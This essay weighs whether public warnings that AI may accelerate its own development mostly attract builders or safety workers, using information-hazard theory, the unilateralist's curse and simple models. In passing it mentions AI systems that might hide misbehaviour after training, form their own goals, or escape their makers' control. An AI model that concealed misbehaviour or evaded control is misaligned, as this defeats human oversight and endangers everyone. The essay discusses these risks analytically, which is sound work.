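# Who acts on warnings that AI could speed up its own development

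## The claim about who acts on warnings

Some people who worry about advanced AI think public warnings that AI could speed up its own development do more harm than good. They say most readers who act on these warnings already want power, wealth or a technological lead and respond by building such AI, while readers who fear large risks do little.

Others reply that the same warnings bring in safety researchers, funders, company employees and lawmakers who can reduce the danger. The disagreement is mostly about facts, namely how many people of each kind respond, how much difference each makes, and what they would have done without the warnings.

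### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Engineers have long used software to write software, so a little of this is not new. The worry is that once AI does most of AI research, people will no longer set the pace and each new model will bring the next one sooner. Press reports often use the term only for the extreme case. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, for example, describes systems that build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes AI as an aid to development from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor and no human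 takes part.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, used growth rates to argue that AI could speed up research suddenly. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model would take about a tenth as much computing each year while the stock of hardware for running models grew about 2.5 times. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as humans do. Total effort then grows by about 6% over the following year, which is hard to tell from the usual 4%. A little over two years after the start, AI matches the human total, and over the next year total effort grows thirteenfold. The 25-fold rate is extrapolated from trends of early 2025, and more effort may not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that depend on slow or expensive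 experiments, such as drug development, to lag. But if growth roughly follows this pattern, AI's contribution would go from barely noticeable to overwhelming in a short time, which is why the warnings are urgent.

The best outside evidence on how much AI had sped up its own development by late 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. People still ran the research, and METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The 1.9 estimate is uncertain, ranging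 from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and dropping to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing the finding "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The finding is a company's forecast about itself. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

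### What a warning contains

An acceleration warning is a public statement that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, and that this is dangerous. Many appeared in 2026. In June, Anthropic issued one and asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that companies must slow down. Later that month, a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the "window for action may close" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). In November, Amodei outlined legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop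 the next one, with an exception for safety work.

Each of these warnings combines a factual claim (a large jump in capability may be near), a claim of danger, and a request. A reader who believes the factual claim but is not worried about the danger has learned from a well-placed insider that an enormous prize may be within reach. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, calls the two ways of seeing the news the competition frame, in which the question is who builds AI first, and the caution frame, in which haste could harm everyone.

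One text can contain both frames. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks the industry to slow down and also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A defence official could read that essay as an argument for hurrying. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar problem. They list a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as one of the dangers. They also recommend raising awareness, so that decision-makers need less time to get up to speed when it matters. A reader who would like to be the one in control would see the takeover they describe as a reward.

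### Information hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, when the information may cause harm or help someone cause it. A mistaken warning that AI could speed up its own development would therefore fall outside his definition, even if it led many people to found AI companies.

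He then sorts the hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a capable developer can work out the details. He adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known.

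Bostrom's argument for the attention hazard is that defenders can unintentionally help an adversary choose how to attack. There are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary who wants to pick the best one faces a "vast search task". If defenders concentrate their worries and public discussion on viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The more accurately defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

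This partly carries over to AI. An ambitious person looking for the next source of wealth or power also has to search for it, and a warning from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time) singles out automating AI research as the avenue that could surpass all the others. The mechanism doesn't require that person to mean any harm. The analogy is weaker when it comes to how long the search takes, because by 2026 the AI industry had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, which people could notice without reading a warning. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm, because discussion makes the idea more salient. He is right that it can, but a definition can't settle whether the added harm is important when the idea is already on front pages.

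Bostrom also doesn't recommend silence as the obvious remedy. He writes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He grants that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, but hopes that it helps. The paper catalogues kinds of harm and explicitly leaves aside how they compare with the benefits of information, so it doesn't prove that warnings backfire.

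Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind over the METR assessment. It let METR publish the headline finding but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, so its choice is weak evidence of where the danger lies, but it does usefully separate the details from the headline. Details of what drives the speed-up are a data hazard, if they are a hazard at all. People who think that warnings backfire are making the more surprising claim that the headline alone, "AI is speeding up AI, and we are frightened", prompts the wrong people to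 act.

### Four premises

Stated in a sentence or two, the claim sounds like a single proposition. It contains at least four:

- Ambitious readers respond to a warning more often than cautious readers do.
- An ambitious reader who responds has more effect on the danger than a cautious reader who responds.
- Cautious readers mostly stay passive.
- Ambitious readers would not have learned the same thing elsewhere, at about the same time.

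These assumptions can fail separately, and the claim doesn't need all of them to the same degree. If cautious readers did nothing, even a few new builders would make the warning harmful on balance, and it would hardly matter how responsive or powerful ambitious readers are. If some cautious readers do act, the claim depends on each builder having a greater effect than each of them. And if ambitious readers would all have learned of the opportunity anyway, the warning did no harm through them, however many went on to build and however much damage they did.

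Before reading a warning, an ambitious reader already wants power, wealth or a technological lead, and a cautious reader is already inclined to avoid large risks. If people were instead called ambitious because they responded by building, the claim that ambitious readers respond by building would be true by definition. It would hold for any warning on any subject, and no survey or company history could count against it.

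The proper definition makes the evidence harder to get, because disposition, unlike behaviour, is mostly invisible. A historian looking back over a successful founder's life will easily find ambition in it, so good evidence has to date from before the warning. It could come from earlier ventures, private letters, or a questionnaire that people fill in before an experimenter shows them anything.

Some cautious people also build AI. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI could speed up medical research, that he was working on its risks by 2016, and that he helped to found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the risk across the industry. This is a chief executive's account of his own motives, written years later, but if it is accurate, he was a cautious man who chose to build. If many builders are like him, warnings could still speed up AI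 by moving cautious readers to build it, and the claim about ambitious readers would be false.

### The comparison in one line

For each group of people whom a warning moves, the effect of the warning is:

*number who act × average effect of each × share who would not have acted anyway*

The last term makes the effect counterfactual, meaning the difference the warning made compared with what would have happened without it. A warning does net harm if the product is larger for people who turn to building than for people who turn to reducing the danger.

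Suppose, using invented numbers, that after reading a warning, five people turn to building AI and 200 turn to safety work. If none of them would have done so otherwise, the warning does net harm only if one builder does more harm than 40 safety workers do good. If four of the builders and 100 of the safety workers would have acted anyway, the warning is responsible for only one builder and 100 safety workers. It then does net harm only if that builder does more harm than the 100 safety workers do good.

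The same headcount can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that none of the 5 builders would have acted without the warning, while 190 of the 200 safety workers would have entered the field anyway. The warning then added 10 safety workers and 5 builders, so it did net harm if one builder does more harm than two safety workers do good. Even a careful count of who works on what can't settle whether the warning helped without an estimate of what those people would have done otherwise.

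The example also shows why response rates mislead. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 readers are ambitious and the other 9,900 are cautious, and that all the builders are ambitious and all the safety workers are cautious. Then 5% of ambitious readers act, against about 2% of cautious ones. Ambitious readers are more than twice as likely to act, as claimed, but the readers who turn to safety work still outnumber the builders by 40 to 1.

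A ratio of 100 is not obviously absurd, because the effect of builders is probably very uneven. Most people who go into AI because of something they read will become one more engineer at a large company, but a few might start a frontier developer or persuade a government to fund one. To use invented numbers again, if each builder had a 1% chance of starting a company that undid the work of 10,000 safety workers, the average builder would outweigh 100 of them. Safety work may be uneven in the same way, since one lawmaker can matter more than a hundred researchers. When a few people account for most of the effect, the average depends on cases too rare for a survey of ordinary readers to catch.

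The formula may also be wrong about who increases the danger and who reduces it. Amodei argues that a careful company can reduce the danger by building AI, because rivals copy its safety practices when recruits and customers reward them, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right on balance, some builders should be counted among those who reduce the danger. Some safety research makes AI systems more useful and so easier to sell, which may increase the danger.

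The share of people who would have acted anyway depends on which warnings we imagine removing. If no one had ever warned that AI could speed up its own development, many careers and perhaps some companies might look different. But if only Amodei's November 2026 essay were missing, readers would still have had his September essay, the statement by the AI pioneers and Anthropic's June warning. Warnings as a whole could have done great harm or great good, even though one more in late 2026 changes very little.

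## The case that warnings mostly move people who want to build

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) encourages readers to talk and write about the risks of advanced AI, but first he gives, through a story, one of the clearest accounts of how such warnings can backfire.

### Hearing half the message

Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. They start with AI's power, because it is easier to understand and because the friend won't worry about haste without first believing that AI could be powerful. The friend comes away sure that AI will be tremendously important, never fully understands why haste is dangerous, and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build it first.

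In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has chosen the competition frame over the caution frame. Someone in the competition frame might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help speed up a company whose leaders seem wise. Someone in the caution frame fears that AI systems will form dangerous goals of their own, or that the people racing to build AI will seize power and make their own values permanent. They might work on trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and try to buy time for safety research. Actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other. Karnofsky is drawn to both, but he fears people will overrate the competition frame by default.

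The friend may not want power or wealth and may only want AI to go well. So this mechanism can turn cautious readers into builders, and it would work even if nobody ambitious ever read a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read a warning, 600 come away believing that AI will be powerful, and 200 of those also understand why haste is dangerous. If 1% of the 400 who took in only the first point start building, and 1% of the 200 who took in both go into safety work, the warning produces four builders and two safety workers.

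Every acceleration warning includes a claim of danger, but Karnofsky doesn't think a bare claim is enough. Calling something dangerous tends to imply that it is powerful and important, so a listener who hears only that AI is risky may react just as the friend did. He also expects people with a vague idea of the danger to stop worrying too soon. If AI systems seem to misbehave less after better training, such people may decide that the problem was smaller than they had thought, when the systems may only have learned to hide the behaviour.

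He worries most about people in and around governments, especially in national security. He thinks government culture is obsessed with staying ahead of other countries, and that officials take less interest in dangers that threaten the whole world at once, such as pandemics. He imagines them concluding, "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". His account of the mistake is plausible. Getting a dangerous weapon before a rival does may be a reasonable response, but if an AI might escape the control of whoever builds it, building it first only makes the danger arrive sooner. An official who has spent a career on rival weapons could easily mistake such an AI for the same kind of problem.

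It is still one person's impression of a culture, though, and Karnofsky cites no study of how officials respond. He writes that he has seen something like the story of the friend play out in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give specific examples. This is a first-hand report that it happens, but without names, nobody can check whether those people would have built AI anyway. He also gives no idea of how many others heard the same message and became more careful.

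Karnofsky still wants people to explain the danger, but in enough depth that a listener could defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He expects this to work better with friends and regular readers than through a viral message. By that standard the warnings of 2026 look risky, since most people learned of them from news reports about an essay or an open letter.

However, misunderstanding can't fully explain why people build. By his own account, Amodei had worked on the risks for years before he helped found Anthropic, so a better explanation of them would not have stopped him.

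### One strong builder

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of AI safety, is more willing than Karnofsky to give up on telling the public. In a forum comment, she wrote that people, organisations and states that learn AI is powerful might try to build it or might be scared of it. She thinks, though she added "not sure!", that the first reaction does more harm than the second does good, because one strong enough builder could kill everyone, while those who are scared would have to stop every builder.

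If she is right, multiplying the number of builders by their average effect understates the harm. That method works when harms and benefits add up, but if any one builder's success would be fatal, worried people have to stop every builder. If they have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all of them is 59% with five builders and 35% with ten. Recruiting another hundred worried people might hardly improve those odds.

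The calculation assumes that each builder has to be dealt with separately, which is questionable. A law, a treaty or a limit on the sale of advanced chips could hold back many builders at once. Similarly, a researcher who finds a cheap way to keep AI under control can give it to every builder, though the builders would have to choose to use it. One success on the cautious side would then have a large effect too.

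Samin argues in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that if all eight billion people knew what many users of LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, already know, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others couldn't develop what they want to. He adds that informing a fairly small subset of people might be enough. Like Leake, he offers this as a judgement, not a finding. They disagree about whether widespread fear leads to control over the people building AI. Millions of worried readers with no say over AI companies would not contradict Leake's argument, but a few worried legislators might.

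Leake also thinks silence affects who learns that AI is powerful. If nobody tells the public, the people who know will disproportionately be those who chose to think hard about it on their own. She expects them to be more reasonable, and more likely to wonder whether they should build it at all. A few reckless exceptions wouldn't refute this, but it is doubtful even as a generalization, because people who think hard about a technology without any prompting are often people who would love to build it. And if lawmakers are among those who haven't heard, silence protects the builders from the people best placed to restrain them.

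Leake's own complaint about OpenAI suggests that warnings are not the main problem. Her biggest criticism is that the company turned its GPT language models into products, made them widely available and created a "giant public frenzy". She thinks there would be more time to make AI safe if OpenAI had kept the models internal. If a popular product does more than any essay to convince people that AI is powerful, withholding the essay gains little. Leake accepts that the knowledge will spread eventually but wants to delay it, and she compares spreading AI tools and insights to hastening the bursting of a dam.

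### The prize for being first

Karnofsky's and Leake's arguments apply to any message that AI is important. A warning about recursive self-improvement also gives people a reason to think that coming first is far better than coming second.

Suppose two companies are three months apart and each new generation of models takes a year to build. The leader is always a quarter of a generation ahead. Now suppose each generation helps build the next in half the time, so the first takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on. After 21 months, the leader finishes its third generation as the follower finishes its second. A little over two months later, the leader has finished its fifth and the follower is still working on its third. The follower is still only three months behind, but the gap has grown from a quarter of a generation to more than two.

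Nobody has observed anything like this. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed covers only one year and doesn't show that the speed will keep doubling. A follower could also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or stealing its models. Above all, the follower would otherwise get the same capabilities three months later, so a two-generation lead is decisive only if the leader can use that time to do something the follower can't undo, such as disabling its rivals' systems.

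An ambitious reader doesn't have to be sure of any of this to act on it. Suppose two companies are competing for profits worth 100. If AI is an important but ordinary technology, the winner might get 60 and the runner-up 40, so hurrying into first place gains 20. If a small lead is decisive, the split might be 95 to 5, and hurrying gains 90. Suppose hurrying also adds a risk of disaster that a company's owner counts as a loss of 30. An owner who was sure AI is ordinary would hold back, but with these invented numbers, a 15% chance that a small lead is decisive is enough to make hurrying worthwhile.

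But a warning should also raise the estimate of personal danger for an ambitious reader who believes all of it, because self-improving AI that escapes everyone's control harms the winner along with everyone else. So the warning encourages that reader to build only if it raises their estimate of the prize by more. Karnofsky's point about comprehension suggests that it often would, because it is easier to picture winning than to follow an argument about why an AI might turn on its makers.

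Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has described the attraction as an insider. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes a blog post he wrote in April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house. He attributed the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intelligence, and wrote that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it". He compared the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, rather than AGI itself, to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most of those who touch it, and said that it makes people do crazy things.

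Altman has seen this more closely than most people, and the philosophy he describes is the most extreme form of the competition frame. But he was writing about his rivals, days after an attack on his home, and he offered OpenAI's willingness to share control as the remedy. PC Gamer questions why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the aim is to make AI democratic. Altman's remark supports the claim that the prize strongly attracts people, but he was talking about people who already ran AI companies, and he didn't say that warnings had led them to build AI.

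The same article mentions a report that OpenAI once considered playing world leaders off against each other by presenting itself as a kind of nuclear weapon they should compete to invest in. If the report is accurate, a government could come to see AI as a competition because of a sales pitch, without hearing a warning.

### The most optimistic judge decides

Warnings could produce too many builders even if every reader cared only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider situations in which any one of several people can start something that affects everyone. Each person judges, with some error, whether it would do good on balance. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably judge it correctly, but one mistaken person is enough to start it, and that will tend to be whoever overestimated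 the benefits most. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and rabbits became the country's most reviled pests.

Let V be the true value of the project, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N judges estimates the value as V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. A judge goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, so the error has to be larger than −V. The chance that a particular judge goes ahead is

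*p* = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of the N judges goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose that the value of building self-accelerating AI is V = −1, and that judges' errors in estimating V are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Then a judge builds only if they overestimate V by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five judges all avoid this mistake is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one builds. With 20 judges, the chance is 97%. This happens even though none of them is greedy or reckless and, on average, 84% of them think that building is a bad idea.

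One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues discuss looks a lot like the competition frame. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and, out of fear, confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, because he had come to think, correctly, that he had overestimated the German threat.

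Ambition makes it more likely that someone will build. If each judge also has a private reason to build that is worth one unit to them, a judge who estimates the public harm exactly right is undecided. Half of the judges then go ahead, and a group of five is as likely to include a builder as a group of 20 public-spirited judges. But this is no longer the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that everyone is aiming at the common good. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that without that assumption, the model no longer implies that people will act too often.

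The distinction is important because honest judges can correct for the curse by raising their bar for going ahead when they know others are weighing the same decision. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the bar should be for projects whose true values average zero with a standard deviation of one. With two judges, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For a project with a true value of −1, the higher bar cuts the chance that any of four judges goes ahead from about 50% to about 9%. Someone who wants the private reward has no reason to make this correction.

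Cautious people can sometimes hold back everyone who is able to do something dangerous. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced broad agreement on guidelines. But the microbiologists shared a profession, and nobody had told them that whoever finished first might control the world.

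Bostrom and colleagues note that the disputed project can be publishing information. So the curse applies to warnings too. If warning people about self-accelerating AI does more harm than good, and 20 well-informed people can each do it, one of them almost certainly will. That should worry anyone about to publish a warning against the advice of most of their colleagues. It is also a problem for Leake, because a policy of silence lasts only until one informed person decides to talk.

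History doesn't obviously support a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents often brought about what people now regard as progress, over their contemporaries' objections. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the concession and lists Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among people who did great good by defying those around them. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it considers the harms widely understood and well-meaning loners a minor factor. If AI resembles weapons in this respect, ambitious people are the ones to worry about, and the unilateralist's curse adds little to the risk.

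*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why the curse usually does less damage than the arithmetic suggests. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, since later stages exist to catch the dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless. According to Armstrong, the exceptions are rare but extreme risks, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. If the standard deviation of their errors is two instead of one, the chance that at least one of five judges builds rises from 58% to 84%.

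Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent. That seems unlikely for people who might build advanced AI, since many of them have read the same essays and worked at the same companies. If they all copied one person's opinion, a hundred judges would be no more likely than one to include someone who decides to build. The table compares independent errors with a case where half of the variance in each judge's error is shared by all the judges.

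| Judges | Chance of at least one builder, independent errors | Chance of at least one builder, half-shared errors | Average number of builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 3.2 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 84% | 16 |

Shared errors make the curse weaker, but they don't remove it.

### When several builders already exist

If judges' errors are independent, going from 20 judges to 100 barely changes the chance that someone builds, because with 20 someone almost certainly does. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others were already training advanced AI, so a new reader who joined them couldn't change whether anyone was building. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a much weaker argument against a new warning than it would have been when few people had considered building such systems and each additional one might have been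 the first to try. Shared errors extend that early period. In the table, they leave a 35% chance that none of 20 judges builds, so more readers can still change the outcome.

More builders can still bring the first success sooner, as the last column of the table suggests. Suppose each builder will succeed at some random moment in the next ten years, independently of the others. With four builders, the first success comes after two years on average. A fifth brings that forward by four months. That matters if safety researchers need the time, and it fits Leake's argument that the aim is delay. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because AI companies use similar methods and are likely to succeed at similar times, and because a fifth company would compete with the others for the same engineers and chips. But a new competitor could also attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere,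 and it could make the others more afraid to slow down.

This objection is weakest against Karnofsky's worry about national security officials. One more start-up among several may change little, but a major government could bring money, secrecy and legal powers that no company has, so it could plausibly be Leake's "strong enough" builder. It could also restrain every company in its jurisdiction, but if its officials adopt the competition frame, it becomes a powerful builder instead of regulating the others.

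## The case that warnings bring in people who reduce the danger

Karnofsky doesn't conclude from the story of the friend that people should have kept quiet. In a footnote, he imagines a world where nobody had tried to raise awareness, so almost nobody knows about the major risks of advanced AI and there is almost no community working on them. That world "might also have more time left before dangerous AI is developed", he writes, but on balance it seems worse to him.

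He therefore accepts that warnings may have cost time. He and Leake disagree only about whether the time was worth more than the people.

### People against time

A simple model shows how much is at stake in that disagreement. Let N be the number of safety researchers and T the number of years before dangerous AI arrives, and suppose the useful work they finish is

*work = T × Nˢ*

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra people can stand in for extra years. If s is 1, twice as many people do twice as much. If s is close to 0, the steps have to follow one another and more people barely help.

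If warnings shorten the time from 15 years to 10, the community has to be 1.5 times as large to make up for the lost time when s is 1, 2.25 times as large when s is 0.5, and about 7.6 times as large when s is 0.2. Karnofsky thinks that without warnings the community would be close to zero. If he means something like 20 people without warnings and 1,000 with them, the larger community more than makes up for the lost time in all three cases.

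The model makes his case look stronger than it is in two ways. First, researchers would start to worry even without warnings once AI products began to do alarming things, so the fair comparison is with a community that starts safety work late. Second, safety research helps only if builders use it, and builders who are afraid of losing a race may not.

Karnofsky is also weighing all efforts to raise awareness together, not one more essay in late 2026.

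### Who already knows

One reason to expect warnings to help is that ambitious people already follow AI closely, while regulators and funders often need to be warned. The heads of AI companies publicly promote AI's potential themselves. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a fictional but heavily researched account of how AI might come to outperform humans, note that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

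Peter Slattery made the same point on a small scale in a January 2023 comment on Karnofsky's essay. He wrote that everyone on LinkedIn was already seeing posts about ChatGPT, so a post about safety was unlikely to alert anyone to AI's potential and lead them to speed it up. But he suspected that most people in his network outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, had never received a message about the more serious risks.

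Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, gives a reason to think that AI builders are hard to surprise. Beren works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and often heard colleagues describe ideas as too dangerous to share. When he learned what the ideas were, he found that some had been published years earlier, with mixed results. So many people compete to make AI more capable that a doctoral student has usually already tried and dropped an idea that seems new. If obscure technical ideas rarely surprise the field, the general idea that AI could speed up AI research won't either.

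This argument works well for founders and engineers but poorly for governments, because an official can want power badly and know little about AI. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a Chinese leader distrusts software companies until hawks in his party persuade him that he can't ignore the AI race, and he then nationalizes the country's AI research. One critic of the scenario doubted that China would need to be alerted to the race, but the character illustrates the kind of official the argument leaves out.

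If 950 of 1,000 technologists already understand what self-improving AI might bring, but only 100 of 1,000 officials and funders do, a warning that reaches everyone newly informs 50 technologists and 900 officials and funders. If one in ten of those 900 then decides that their country must build such AI first, those 90 people outnumber the newly informed technologists. The better the argument works for technologists, the more the outcome depends on the officials Karnofsky worries about and on what the other 810 of the 900 do.

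### Restraint needs many people

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that a company can build AI in secret, but a law or treaty can't bind people who have never heard of the problem. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares says that people who believe this should say so openly instead of talking about job losses, terrorists using chatbots or the water that data centres consume.

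He thinks listeners notice when someone argues for a worry that isn't their real one, and stop trusting that person. He also argues that measures against fake videos, or even against bioterrorism, would do little to stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to that one. In his experience, the caution is probably unnecessary. At one dinner, guests who were "concerned about AI" brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and a sitting elected official replied that he was more urgently worried about recursively self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years.

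That official had evidently heard an acceleration warning and responded with fear rather than ambition. Soares adds, however, that the Washington officials who agree with him "lack the power" to solve the problem unless far more officials, in the United States and abroad, get involved. This is the strongest reason to think that restraint can't be achieved entirely in private. If a law needs 51 votes out of 100, the first 50 converts have no effect until one more joins them, whereas each new builder adds to the danger straight away. A campaign of warnings could therefore look harmful for years and still turn out to be worthwhile, or it could stall at 50 votes and do only harm.

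Private briefings might still win converts, as Soares's seem to have done, and a few well-chosen conversations carry less risk than a bestseller. But legislators who want to impose costs on a rich industry have to give voters a reason, and foreign governments that don't believe in the danger are likely to see a call for restraint as a trick.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that blunt talk works on officials. He writes that people who think AI could end the world "often don't recognize how completely crazy they sound" to policymakers already dealing with a land war in Europe and upheaval in the trading system. Soares reports the opposite experience. Both are generalizing from their own conversations, and Clark's company sells AI.

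Soares also quotes advance praise from former security officials, which bears on Karnofsky's impression of them. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but favoured prudent steps against the worst case. He had read the whole book and came away with something close to the caution frame. This is thin evidence about his colleagues, because publishers print praise, and a general who finished the book determined to build the technology first would be unlikely to provide any.

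Some people discussing the book still see AI as a competition between countries. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, an anonymous reader wrote that if nuclear weapons didn't exist, they would want the United States to get them as soon as possible and wouldn't trust any deal with another country not to research them. The objection is reasonable, and answering it requires a way to check whether the other side is cheating, which more publicity doesn't provide.

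According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and several co-authors recommended in July 2026 that the major powers agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo said that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check on them.

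Such a deal would rely partly on public knowledge, so nobody could reach it by keeping quiet. But it would require much more than a warning. Companies would have to be open about everything except the weights, including the details that Anthropic redacted from the METR assessment. Rivals could do little with those details if a slowdown were already in force, but companies that opened up first would have sped up their rivals for nothing if the slowdown never came.

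### Recruits and critics

People can't choose to work on a problem they have never heard of. Beren argues against secrecy by pointing to how AI research grew after 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the modern boom in AI. If only that year's experts had been allowed to know about new advances, he says, almost everyone who has contributed since would never have entered the field. He expects alignment to need many people building on each other's work too, and doubts that the insiders who happen to be there at the beginning will have most of the ideas.

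Beren is writing mainly about technical ideas, and he would still keep quiet about a technique that made training a hundred times faster. He thinks people should treat an idea as too dangerous to share only if they have strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical conference paper does, works in real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and is no more useful for safety than for capability. An acceleration warning contains no technique, so this test would easily allow its publication. But the test only counts ideas the field doesn't already know, and Bostrom's attention hazards can come from ideas that are already public, so we can't use the test to judge whether those hazards matter.

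His point about criticism does carry over to warnings, and *AI 2027* is an example. Its writers offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited sceptics to bet against them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) replies to some of the resulting criticism. Peter Johnson had pointed out that one of their forecasting models assumed such steep growth that it would predict AGI within a few years even if the starting point were "a sloth with an abacus". They admitted they had built that part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and promised to make clearer how much it influenced their conclusions.

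Steve Newman challenged the speed-up itself. The forecast compressed about a hundred years of ordinary progress into roughly one, which he put at a 250-fold acceleration. That would require every part of the research to speed up, because if just 1% of the work stays at its old pace, the whole can't go more than 100 times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. The team endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems better than the best human researchers would leave no such tasks to slower humans, and that Newman should have asked whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress.

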